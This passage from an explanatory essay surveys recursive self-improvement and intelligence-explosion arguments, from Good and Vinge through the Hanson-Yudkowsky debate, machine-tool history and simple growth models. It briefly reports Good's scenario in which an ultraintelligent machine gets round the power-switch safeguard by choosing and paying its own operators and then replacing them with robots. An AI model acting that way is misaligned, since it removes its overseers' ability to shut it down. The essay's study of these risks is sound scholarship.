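# Tools that make better tools: recursive self-improvement and the case for preparing for a singularity

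## The two claims and where they came from

People use tools to make tools, and a better tool often makes the next one easier to build. Recursive self-improvement is a process of this kind in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Writers on artificial intelligence have drawn two claims from the idea. The first is that tools that improve tools can set off runaway progress once machines do enough of the design work. The second is that the world should prepare for that outcome now, before anyone can be certain it will happen.

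A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone might expect runaway progress and think preparation useless, or doubt that it will happen and still want to prepare, as people insure houses that will probably never burn. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the first claim its best-known form in 1965 and published the second in 1970.

### What the words mean

The first claim depends on a wide definition of a tool as anything that people or machines make in order to do or make something else. Lathes, spreadsheets and AI models are all tools in this sense. A tool by this definition does not have to obey its user.

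Recursive self-improvement is narrower than it sounds, because the thing that improves has to be the ability to improve. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this sense of the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, who distinguished it from gains in task performance in 2001 and 2007. A chess program that trains itself to play better chess has improved itself, but the improvement isn't recursive unless playing better chess also helps it build better chess programs. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes three cases. A system may revise its behaviour within one episode and keep nothing, carry the change into later work, or change the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit its future updates. The paper reserves the term "recursive" for the third case.

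The term "recursive self-improvement" covers more than a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computing infrastructure together. A laboratory whose staff use this year's model to build next year's could therefore qualify, but only if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. A larger share of work done by AI is not enough. The same paper reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for a stronger case, in which AI systems do most of the work of producing, checking and installing successive improvements under limited human direction.

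The first claim is about open-ended self-improvement, but much of the current literature is about something more modest. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, criticizes the use of words like "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" for very different ambitions. It separates open-ended self-improvement from bounded self-refinement, which is already industrial practice.

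An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that comes from machines designing better machines. It is one possible result of recursive self-improvement, which could also proceed slowly or stop. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* divides the idea by how much of the AI industry the feedback loop includes. Better software alone drives the first type. The second also needs better chip technology, and the third needs AI to improve chip production as well. Each type involves longer delays than the one before, since training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory.

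The last of the four terms, "singularity", has the messiest history. It means a point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before.

### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life. Both seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. This is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though people often cite it as von Neumann's own statement. Ulam quotes von Neumann directly in the previous sentence, on a different subject, but puts no quotation marks around this one, and he doesn't say which of them chose the word "singularity". The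 passage also doesn't mention machines designing machines.

Von Neumann came closer to that idea in lectures from 1949, quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012). His version of tools that make better tools involved a threshold of complexity for automata that build other automata. Automata below the threshold can build only simpler ones, while those above it could build others more complex and more capable than themselves, and the process could become "explosive".

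Good had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, and thought about the subject for years. Muehlhauser's timeline lists a 1959 paper in which Good wrote of having a good enough machine design a better one, and of the "explosion" that would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a small further percentage. The next step was to educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than any science had ever seen, and guessed that it would arrive in 1978. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of an explosion would lie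 in specially bred human geniuses, but thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

The most widely quoted version is from Good (1965). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than any that people can design, and better than itself. An "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

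Good's argument moves from a machine that designs better than people do to one that can design something better than itself. This follows if people designed the first machine, because a better designer can then improve on their work. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) spells out this step before restating the whole argument as premises. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including AI research, so the argument begins after what may be the hardest part. Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the money.

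The journalist James Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that quotations almost always leave out the proviso about docility, and Chalmers's quotation stops just short of it. The proviso makes Good's promise depend on the machine explaining how people can control it, a condition Good did not claim to know how to meet. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reprints the full paragraph, also includes the next sentence, where Good finds it curious that the point comes up so seldom outside science fiction.

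Despite this, Good opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would do so within the twentieth century. Barrat found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, writing in the third person, suspected that "survival" in that opening line should now read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines.

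The second claim dates from between those two positions. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. Good argued, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, that even if the chance of getting such a machine soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to consider them. Good hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. The same article explains that the obvious safeguard, having a person control the power switch, might fail because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

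### Vinge's forecast

According to Chalmers, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" to this subject in a 1983 opinion article. Vinge spread it ten years later with a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the written version of the talk, predicted that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. To avoid the vagueness of earlier AI forecasts, Vinge added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the prediction mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers,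 and biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity. He argued that when such intelligence drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale, and old models of the world will stop working. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have had only normal progress in mind. Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. This point is about control, because an ultraintelligent machine would still be a tool in the wide sense of something made to do or make something else, but it might not serve anyone.

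The essay also discusses ordinary tools. Vinge listed symptoms that should appear as the singularity approached, including the automation of higher and higher levels of work, and cited the software of 1993 as an early example. He wrote that programs for symbolic mathematics and for computer-aided design and manufacturing had already freed people from most low-level drudgery, leaving the truly productive work to a smaller and more elite fraction of humanity. Another symptom was that radical ideas were becoming commonplace faster, in about eighteen months instead of the decades it took in the 1960s, though Vinge admitted that this might only be an ageing writer losing imagination. Part of the essay argues that computers that make people cleverer could lead to the same result as AI more easily, an idea that the engineer Douglas Engelbart had turned into a research programme in the 1960s.

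Symptoms like these are weak evidence, since drudgery would also disappear in a world of steady progress. Vinge's description of what failure would look like is more useful, and it makes the whole forecast depend on whether machines could take over design. If machine minds were impossible, or brains far more powerful than most people at the time supposed, nobody would manage to automate the design work that further progress required. Hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines that nobody could improve further.

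Vinge was ambivalent about preparation. He argued that every advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that laws against it only ensure someone else gets there first. But he also wrote that people start the process and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", even if it isn't clear which conditions would be right.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" had come to mean several different theses. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI risk, Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

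| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Chief advocate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady acceleration | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil |
| Unpredictable horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future beyond that point is unknowable | Vernor Vinge |
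| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology; once technology improves intelligence, the loop closes | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until physical limits stop it | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly conflict. LessWrong's *Singularity* records that Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, puts the singularity in 2045 by extending trends in information technology. But if minds beyond human understanding arrive before then, nobody can extend the trends past that point, and if those minds speed up research, the trends will no longer hold. So evidence for one meaning of "singularity" can count against another. Fifty years of smooth growth in computing power would support steady acceleration, but it would be little evidence of whether an explosion is coming.

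Both claims about tools depend on "singularity" meaning an intelligence explosion, which is the main subject of what follows. Chalmers also treats this as the core sense of the word. He distinguishes it from a loose sense, fast change with unpredictable results, and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Physics appears to rule out the strict sense, but an explosion that stopped well short of infinity could still leave human abilities far behind.

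### The argument in six premises

Put together, the two claims make a single argument.

1. Tools already help to make tools.
2. AI can close the loop by doing the designing.
3. The gains from each round outpace the rising difficulty of making further gains.
4. No outside bottleneck stops the process early. (A bottleneck is a step or input that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the whole.)
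5. The result would be fast and hard to reverse.
6. Some useful measures against the dangers have to start beforehand, because they take a long time to work.

The conclusion is that preparation should begin now.

With the word "unquestionably", Good goes straight from the second premise to the explosion, and most of the later dispute is about the steps he skips. People who reject premise 3 can accept that AI will design AI and still expect each step to take more effort than the last one saved. Those who reject premise 4 may expect a sharp acceleration that soon runs short of chips, electricity or time for experiments. Premises 5 and 6 are about what to do. Someone could accept all the earlier premises and still prefer to wait, believing that a slow or reversible change leaves time to respond, or that nothing done this early would help.

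The premises also all have to be true, so the argument is weaker than any one of them. Suppose someone gives each of premises 2 to 5 a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. On those numbers, the explosion probably doesn't happen. Good argued in 1970 that a chance well below 50% can still be reason enough to start preparing. Whether it is depends on how much early measures cost and how much they would achieve.

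## Tools that made better tools before AI

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that tools already help to make tools. Its history is also relevant to the harder premises, because engineers used tools to make better tools long before AI, and this never led to runaway improvement. Around 1800, a London machinist used screws to build lathes that cut better screws. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones.

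### When one tool aids another

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson opened by saying that one type of tool "aids" another if people use it when they improve the other. A file aids lathes if a machinist uses it to make a better lathe than anyone had before, but using it to mend an old lathe doesn't count.

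Tools can aid one another in a cycle. If A aids B, B aids C, C aids D and D aids A, then a better A eventually helps produce an even better A. Hanson thought such cycles contribute to ordinary economic growth, and that a set of tools can improve especially quickly when the cycle is short and each tool helps the next a lot. He called these bursts of mutual improvement "storms" and claimed that they usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

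Hanson didn't list the three in that post, but a few days later he wrote of humans displacing chimps, farmers displacing hunters and industry displacing farming. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson (2022) gave rough doubling times for these changes. Human culture let the population double about every 250,000 years, farming cut that to about a thousand years, and under industry the economy doubles every fifteen years. Growth was fairly steady between these changes. Neither writing nor electronic computing changed the growth rate at the time, according to Hanson, though both look like inventions that should have sped up all later invention.

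Three events are a small sample, and the prehistoric figures can only be rough. Hanson also credits the jumps to better ways of spreading innovations, which differ from better tools for making them, and he is least sure about the cause of the most recent jump. He expects another jump within about 150 years, after which the economy would double every few weeks or months. Runaway loops are therefore rare in his history, but it doesn't rule them out.

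### Maudslay's screws and lathes

The shortest aid cycle has two tools, and the screw and the lathe nearly form one. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. To cut a screw thread, the tool has to move exactly the same distance along the metal with every turn, and the simplest way to move it is with another screw, called the lead screw. A machinist therefore needs an accurate screw to build a lathe that cuts accurate screws.

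Before 1800, people made screw threads by hand. Anthony Robinson, a workman in Birmingham, made a screw seven feet long by wrapping a cylinder in paper marked with slanting lines, pricking the lines through into the metal, and chiselling and filing out the groove. He then cast a soft metal nut around the rough thread, fixed cutters to it, and turned it by hand along the screw to finish the thread. Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* (1916), a chapter from Joseph Roe's history of toolmakers, describes this and several other methods, including the one the London machinist Henry Maudslay used to make his first lead screws.

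Maudslay mounted a cylinder of wood, tin or brass so that it could spin, and pressed a hard, crescent-shaped knife against it at a carefully measured angle. As the cylinder turned, the knife bit into it and pushed it steadily sideways, while a second tool cut the thread. He made hundreds of screws this way and, around 1797, built the best of them into a screw-cutting lathe about three feet long. The cutting tool sat in a slide rest, a carriage that held it rigidly and ran along the bed of the lathe, so a worker no longer had to guide it by hand.

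This lathe needed a different lead screw for every spacing of thread. In about 1800 Maudslay built another that needed only one, because changing its gears changed how fast the lead screw turned relative to the work. It had 28 interchangeable gears, with 15 to 50 teeth each, and its lead screw had 30 threads to the inch. With a 15-tooth gear on the work and a 50-tooth gear on the lead screw, the tool moved a hundredth of an inch per turn of the work and cut 100 threads to the inch, the finest thread among the sample screws on the machine. One of the best screws from lathes of this design was five feet long with 50 threads to the inch. Instrument makers used it to mark astronomical scales with divisions too fine to see without a microscope.

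Maudslay's solid metal machine combined parts that already existed. A French book of 1569 shows a lead screw, a lathe from about 1740 used gears to connect a lead screw to the workpiece, and slide rests existed by 1772. The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* gives the accuracy of another of his machines as several thousandths of an inch, when most turners still used wooden lathes of a medieval design.

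A lathe can't make a better lathe by itself. *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480* notes that Maudslay's lathe could only transfer to the work "whatever accuracy is built into it". Without some correction, each new lathe would have inherited the errors of the last. Holtzapffel explains in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws* how Maudslay made screws more accurate than the ones he started with. He turned the lead screw end for end, or used different parts of it, so that its errors would fall in different places. He also yoked two lead screws together so that the tool followed the average of their motions.

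After much of this, Maudslay had a brass screw seven feet long that was off by less than a sixteenth of an inch, or under one part in 1,300. Gears could hardly correct so small an error, since correcting even one part in a thousand would have taken a pair with 1,000 and 999 teeth. Instead, he attached the cutting tool to a bent lever with one arm ten times as long as the other, and the long arm followed a slightly slanted bar. If the bar slants by five-eighths of an inch over its length, the lever pulls the tool back by a sixteenth, so a screw that is too long can be used to cut one of the right length.

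Measurement limited all this, because Maudslay could correct only the errors he could find. In 1810 he and a friend each made a fifteen-inch screw by different methods. The screws matched along their whole length, and both men thought them perfect until the instrument maker Edward Troughton put them under two microscopes and found errors everywhere. Both men went back to work and eventually succeeded. Maudslay also used screws to build measuring instruments, including a bench micrometer that he named after England's highest judge because its measurements were final. Science Museum Group's *Maudslay's Lord Chancellor bench micrometer* dates it to 1805. It could measure differences of a thousandth of an inch.

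The cycle ran from screws to lathes and instruments and back to screws, and each time a person had to notice what was wrong and work out how to fix it. There were longer cycles too. Maudslay's firm built steam engines, and a steam engine drove one of his later lathes. By about 1830 he had a lathe that could bore engine cylinders up to ten feet across.

*From Art to Science in Manufacturing* (Bohn, 2005) draws on a study of the gunmaker Beretta. Because Beretta's product changed so little over the centuries, changes in how the firm made it are easy to see. In the table, "rework" is the share of all work spent fixing defects.

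| Era | Reached Beretta | Began elsewhere | Productivity gain over the previous era | Rework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early machine tools | 1810 | 1800 | 4 times | 80% |
| Interchangeable parts | 1860 | 1830 | 3 times | 50% |
| Scientific management | 1928 | 1900 | 3 times | 25% |
| Statistical process control | 1950 | 1930 | 1.5 times | 8% |
| Numerical control | 1976 | 1960 | 3 times | 2% |
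| Computer-integrated manufacturing | 1987 | – | 3 times | 0.5% |

Multiplied together, the gains come to nearly 500 times. If the loop had been speeding itself up, the gains should have grown or the eras should have come closer together. The gains didn't grow. The eras did arrive at Beretta faster towards the end, but the dates elsewhere show much less of a trend, with gaps of 30, 70, 30 and 30 years. The gains are from only one firm, and some came from statistics, management and electronics rather than from machine tools. On these figures, machine tools look like a weak loop, in which better tools raise the rate of further improvement only slightly.

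### How the skills spread

Machine tools improved across a whole industry, and no single workshop kept the gains to itself. The standard account of how this happened in the United States is *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1963), which follows tools and the people who knew how to use them from one trade to the next.

Firearms makers developed milling machines and ways of forging parts in dies. Die forging reached sewing machine factories by 1856. A man who had worked in firearms later ran the foundry at one of these factories and introduced a press for making moulds. In 1878 Albert Pope made his first bicycles in a corner of a sewing machine plant in Hartford. Bicycles needed ball bearings, and only grinding machines could finish the hardened steel balls to an identical size. Locomotive builders adopted lathes that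 toolmakers had developed for bicycle hubs. By 1905 many firms that had made only bicycles five years earlier were making mainly cars.

Rosenberg called this technological convergence. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles have different uses, but their makers faced many of the same problems in shaping metal. In *Technological change in ICT*, Bresnahan (2019) describes the result as a pool of knowledge that toolmakers built up collectively by serving many kinds of customer and competing with one another. Once one trade had paid for a solution, others could use it. Rosenberg complained that economists, influenced by Joseph Schumpeter, focused too much on breakthroughs and too little on the combined effect of small innovations.

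Workers carried much of this knowledge from shop to shop. Maudslay had been foreman to the lockmaker Joseph Bramah and left to start his own shop because Bramah would not pay him more than 30 shillings a week. Joseph Whitworth, James Nasmyth and several other leading toolmakers of the next generation worked for Maudslay, and copies of his standard screw threads spread to other shops. His firm was one of the best in the world for years, but it couldn't stop others from learning its methods.

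Thomson (2010), in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, found the same pattern at the Brown and Sharpe company, which trained workers who left to set up inventive firms. His figures also allow a rough test of whether better tools made people better at inventing tools. American firms used almost no machine tools in 1820 and about 1,050,000 in 1930. Patents for metalworking lathes rose from fewer than one a year around 1840 to more than 90 a year around 1920, but the number of machinists also rose greatly. Dividing Thomson's lathe patent figures by his machinist figures gives about 13 patents a year per 100,000 machinists around 1850, 45 around 1870 and 11 around 1920.

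Measured by patents, invention grew mostly because more people were doing it. Patents are a crude measure because they count minor adjustments and major advances equally, and some of the most important early machines were never patented. Lathes may also have become harder to improve. If so, better tools could have helped a good deal by keeping the rate from falling further.

### Engelbart's plan

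Unlike anyone in the machine tool industry, Engelbart was trying to make the loop run faster. His 1962 report for the Stanford Research Institute, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed using computers to make people better at understanding and solving complex problems. In a passage quoted by Nielsen (2015), Engelbart described a way of life in which hunches and trial and error exist alongside powerful concepts, better notation and electronic aids, rather than "isolated clever tricks" for particular situations. He therefore wanted to improve a person together with their language, methods, training and machines.

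Engelbart came to distinguish three levels of work, A, B and C. A is the job itself, B is improving how people do the job, and C is improving how they make improvements. Only C is recursive in the previous section's sense. In an office that writes reports, for example, writing them is A and building a better text editor for the writers is B. Finding a faster way to build and test editors is C, and it makes every later editor come sooner.

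He also had a rule, which he called bootstrapping, that the team should use what it built. When toolmakers write their software and documents with their own tools, any improvement immediately helps the people who make the next one, so the aid cycle is about as short as it can be. They also find faults quickly. But the tools may come to suit only the people who made them.

The team built a working system, and in 1968 Engelbart demonstrated it to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. It was the first time the public had seen a computer mouse, and the demonstration also included on-screen text editing, video conferencing, email and hypertext, the linked text that the web later used. In the early 1970s, Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.

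### Hanson and Yudkowsky on why it failed

Hanson introduced his discussion of Engelbart with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that aid one another and plans to spend millions improving them rapidly. It will sell almost nothing and keep its best tools for its own toolmakers until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. An investor might back the plan even if it had only a tiny chance of success, and Hanson asked what it would take to convince anyone that the chance was even that large.

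Hanson thought Engelbart had come closer to the UberTool plan than anyone else he knew of, though Engelbart never talked of taking over the world. Engelbart had seen very early that computer tools could improve one another, knew in detail what those tools would look like, and had a skilled team working on them for years. Yet the tools didn't seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools.

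Hanson doubted that Engelbart had missed any big idea. He thought that even travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software wouldn't have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights before they work well, and these usually build up across a large community of people who make and use them. If that is why UberTool fails, Hanson asked, why should anyone expect a small team of AIs, or a single one, to do better?

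This fits the history of machine tools very well. A drawing of a lead screw was available in 1569, but Maudslay's lathe came only after more than two centuries of other people's work. Hanson's explanation doesn't settle why the community has to be large, though. Each human inventor may be slow and know only a few things, so that thousands of insights take thousands of people. In that case, enough AI workers might replace them. Or the insights may come from using tools in many different trades, as they did with guns and bicycles, and then a closed team would lack them however clever it was.

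Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools didn't help with the hard part of the work. Good sentences and good designs come from processes in the brain that people can't observe, so people easily overestimate how much of the effort goes into the parts they can see. Suppose Engelbart thought that using the typewriter took up ten times as much of a writer's mental effort as it really did. Then a tool that he expected to make writers 20% more productive would make them only 2% more productive.

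Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that a large gain could still fail to produce further gains. For example, an optimizing compiler translates programs into a form a computer can run and makes them faster. Run on its own code, it might make itself 50% faster, but only once, because speed doesn't help it find more improvements. Software engineers were in a similar position if their tools sped up their typing but didn't help them invent.

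Yudkowsky also argued that such gains are too small for the team to overtake a world with a thousand times as many brains. If a 50% gain leads to a further 10% and then a further 1%, the team becomes about 67% more productive. Most of what it relies on, including its chips and electricity, also comes from outside. If the team makes only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up the whole by 0.5%, which he thought nobody would notice. Universities and companies routinely put obstacles in front of their scientists that waste more than 10% of their potential.

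This explains why the tools themselves did very well, which Hanson's account mentions only in passing. Computer mice did take over the world, as Yudkowsky put it, but as part of ordinary economic growth. A team that sells its tool to everyone gives everyone the same boost. Later engineers used computers to help design computer chips, and Yudkowsky accepted that some such uses came close to a repeating cycle. He still didn't think the cycle would have been strong enough to sustain itself, even if Engelbart had made his own chips and electricity.

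All the percentages are illustrations, which weakens the reply. Neither man measured how much faster Engelbart's team worked with its own tools, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading "heavily between the lines" of a single paper. The team also lost its funding, so we can't tell what its loop would have done with more money. But if the tools had made the team several times faster than its rivals, it is hard to see why the team couldn't find another backer.

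Yudkowsky and Hanson both thought that a small group gets most of its progress from the outside world, and that this was why Engelbart could not have pulled far ahead of it. They disagreed about whether the same would be true of an AI. Yudkowsky thought it would be "a different story" if the tool were itself a mind, because it could take over more and more of the thinking that the outside world had been doing. Hanson saw no reason to expect AIs to build on their own successes any more than human tool teams do. Engelbart's experience doesn't show who was right, because none of his tools could invent things themselves.

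## When a loop of improvement speeds itself up

Intel designs its chips on computers that contain Intel chips. In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam used this fact to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Faster chips let Intel run more sophisticated simulations and leave more of the work to its design software, so each product makes the company better at designing the next one. Naam thought of companies like Intel and Google as superhuman intelligences, because large teams with good software can do things that no single person can. These companies had been improving themselves for years, yet their growth slowed as they got bigger. He concluded that positive feedback is powerful but usually comes with negative feedback that slows it.

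The writer Magnus Vinding quotes Naam at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from a book first published in 2016, and extends his argument. Vinding argues that building new machines already takes an enormous collection of tools as well as human ingenuity, including computers that do calculations no person could. Even a million times as many programmers would soon run short of chips and energy, so he asks whether the whole economy can grow explosively. He accepts that the world economy's growth rate has jumped before, but thinks recent trends in growth and computer hardware give reason to doubt that it will explode.

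A company's growth is a poor measure of such a loop, since a chip maker can run out of new customers while its chips keep improving as fast as ever. But the objection also applies to the chips themselves. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, often given as every 18 months. The doublings didn't come closer together, as they should have if better chips had made engineers much better at designing chips and nothing else had changed.

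### Yudkowsky's test

Yudkowsky had dealt with a version of this objection in 2008, during his debate with Hanson. His post *Sustained Strong Recursion* begins with a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After hearing about compound interest, the friend buys a single ten-year bond for $10,000, which pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 as well. The friend is delighted that money earned has increased the power to earn more. But total earnings after t years have only gone from 100,000t dollars to 100,500t, so they still grow linearly, at a slightly higher rate.

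The friend needs to repeat the process. Someone who owns $100,000 of bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest increases the total by 4% a year, so each addition is larger than the last. Investing 0.1% of all earnings, including interest, would also create a loop, but one so weak that its effects would take a very long time to show.

To tell these cases apart, Yudkowsky imagined the friend receiving an unexpected $10,000. If the friend buys exactly $100 of bonds every year whatever happens, the windfall makes no lasting difference to income, but if the friend invests half of any money that turns up, income rises and stays higher. The same test can be applied to technology by asking how much a sudden gain from outside would raise the rate of progress. In a strong loop, better tools repeatedly make further improvement much faster. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools were more like low-interest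 bonds.

He then applied the test to Intel. Suppose its engineers in 2008 had only computers from 1998, or had sealed computers from 2018 that they could run but not study. Yudkowsky guessed that the doubling time for chips would change only slightly, from 18 months to 19 in the first case and 17 in the second. He assumed that Intel spent far less on computing than on salaries and factories, so computing power probably wasn't what held its engineers back. He had never worked at Intel, and invited anyone who had to correct him.

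A reader called GenericThinker wrote that engineers have to simulate a chip with billions of transistors before making it, and that machines from 1998 couldn't simulate the newest research chips at all. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together and still spend only a small part of its income on them. A commenter called Jed, who had worked at Intel, explained that this wouldn't generally work because software that runs well on many processors at once is hard to write and much harder to change, and few people can do it.

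Jed thought that more computing power sped up progress at Intel, probably almost in proportion. With computers from ten years in the future, the company might finish a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, and developing a new process takes physical experiments that faster computers can't speed up. Jed therefore cautiously assumed that the better computers wouldn't speed up process development at all. Intel would instead use them to try far more radical designs with the same number of transistors. Yudkowsky said he hadn't known that chip design relied so heavily on physical simulation.

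Jed also mentioned that design cycles at Intel had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. If he was right, faster computers helped the engineers enormously, but the chips' growing complexity offset that help, as may also have happened with lathes. This matters for Naam's argument because it makes a steady pace weak evidence that better tools did little.

The test may also be too narrow. Tim Tyler, the commenter whose view Yudkowsky was attacking, pointed out that Intel's chips help people all over the world, including those who write the software and design the monitors that Intel's engineers use. Giving new computers to Intel alone would miss most of that loop, so a fair test of Vinding's version would have to give them to everybody.

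### Running on computers instead of using them

In Yudkowsky's next thought experiment, the engineers and everyone else in the economy are uploads, human minds that run as software on the chips the engineers design. Their robotic hands and eyes speed up along with their minds. When chips double in speed, the engineers think twice as fast, and the planets seem to them to move half as fast across the sky.

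If these engineers, who run on computers, suddenly get chips from six doublings ahead, with no new knowledge of how to make them, their progress per calendar year rises by a factor of 64. All of their work speeds up, including the parts that nobody has managed to automate. Human engineers using the same chips would still think at the old speed, so only the work done by their computers would speed up.

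AI research could move gradually from one situation towards the other. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. They argue that AI may differ in how much of the work it does to produce its successor. As AI takes over more research tasks, each advance in software speeds up a larger part of the process. They also suggest that if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or they worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically, so a large increase in their number or speed ought to matter too.

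That doesn't follow automatically. Removing nine tenths of the researchers would take people off the most promising ideas, while having ten times as many might add people working on less promising ones. Still, changing the number of researchers is a better analogy than the computers on Intel's desks, because it changes the research effort itself.

### How doublings get shorter

The uploads are useful mainly because their progress is easy to calculate. Yudkowsky starts from a version of Moore's law in which computer speed s doubles every 18 months, so that s = e^t if time t is in suitable units. For the uploads, he replaces calendar time with y, the amount of time they have experienced. Speed is now s = e^y. But they experience time at the speed of their computers, so y itself grows at the rate s:

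dy/dt = e^y

The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months of thinking in 9 calendar months. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months, and the next takes 2.25. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … stays below 36 months however many terms are added, so infinitely many doublings would fit into three years.

The engineers in this calculation get their faster chips only at the end of each doubling, whereas speed in the equation rises continuously, so everything happens sooner. Rearranging the equation as e^(−y) dy = dt and integrating both sides from zero gives t = 1 − e^(−y). Speed has doubled when e^y = 2, at t = 1/2, and doubled again when e^y = 4, at t = 3/4. One unit of time is 18 months divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 26 months. The first three doublings therefore take roughly 13, 6.5 and 3.2 months, and speed becomes infinite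 after about 26 months instead of 36.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had worked out nearly the same thing in 1985, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Solomonoff supposed that AI would one day do the work behind Moore's law. If the first doubling then took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and the process would reach infinity after four years.

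Yudkowsky said his own version was not "the tiniest bit realistic", and he thought it missed the interesting part of the problem because the uploads only get faster, never smarter. Hanson's more basic objection was that "recursive" could mean two things. If it means growth that accelerates, it's an open question whether sped-up researchers would be recursive at all. If it means a loop of factors that each help the next to grow, it's an open question whether the loop accelerates, since many such loops don't. Hanson added that the model was "extremely stark" and left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

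Yudkowsky largely agreed about the loops, but replied that closing one doesn't always make progress accelerate. A closed loop can get stuck for a billion years at a stage where research produces nothing new. Whether a loop accelerates depends on how much it gains from each extra bit of research, and the upload model simply assumes that amount.

### The growth equation

Economists have a standard way of putting that answer into the model, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The research group Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI. With slightly different letters, the equation is:

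dA/dt = k × L^a × A^(1−b)

Here A is the performance of a technology, such as how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing, L is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much more effort speeds up progress. If a = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If a = 0.5, they make it only 41% faster, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly progress gets harder as A rises. If b = 0, each doubling of A takes as much effort as the last one, and if b = 1, it takes twice as much.

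Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the fraction by which performance rises per unit of time:

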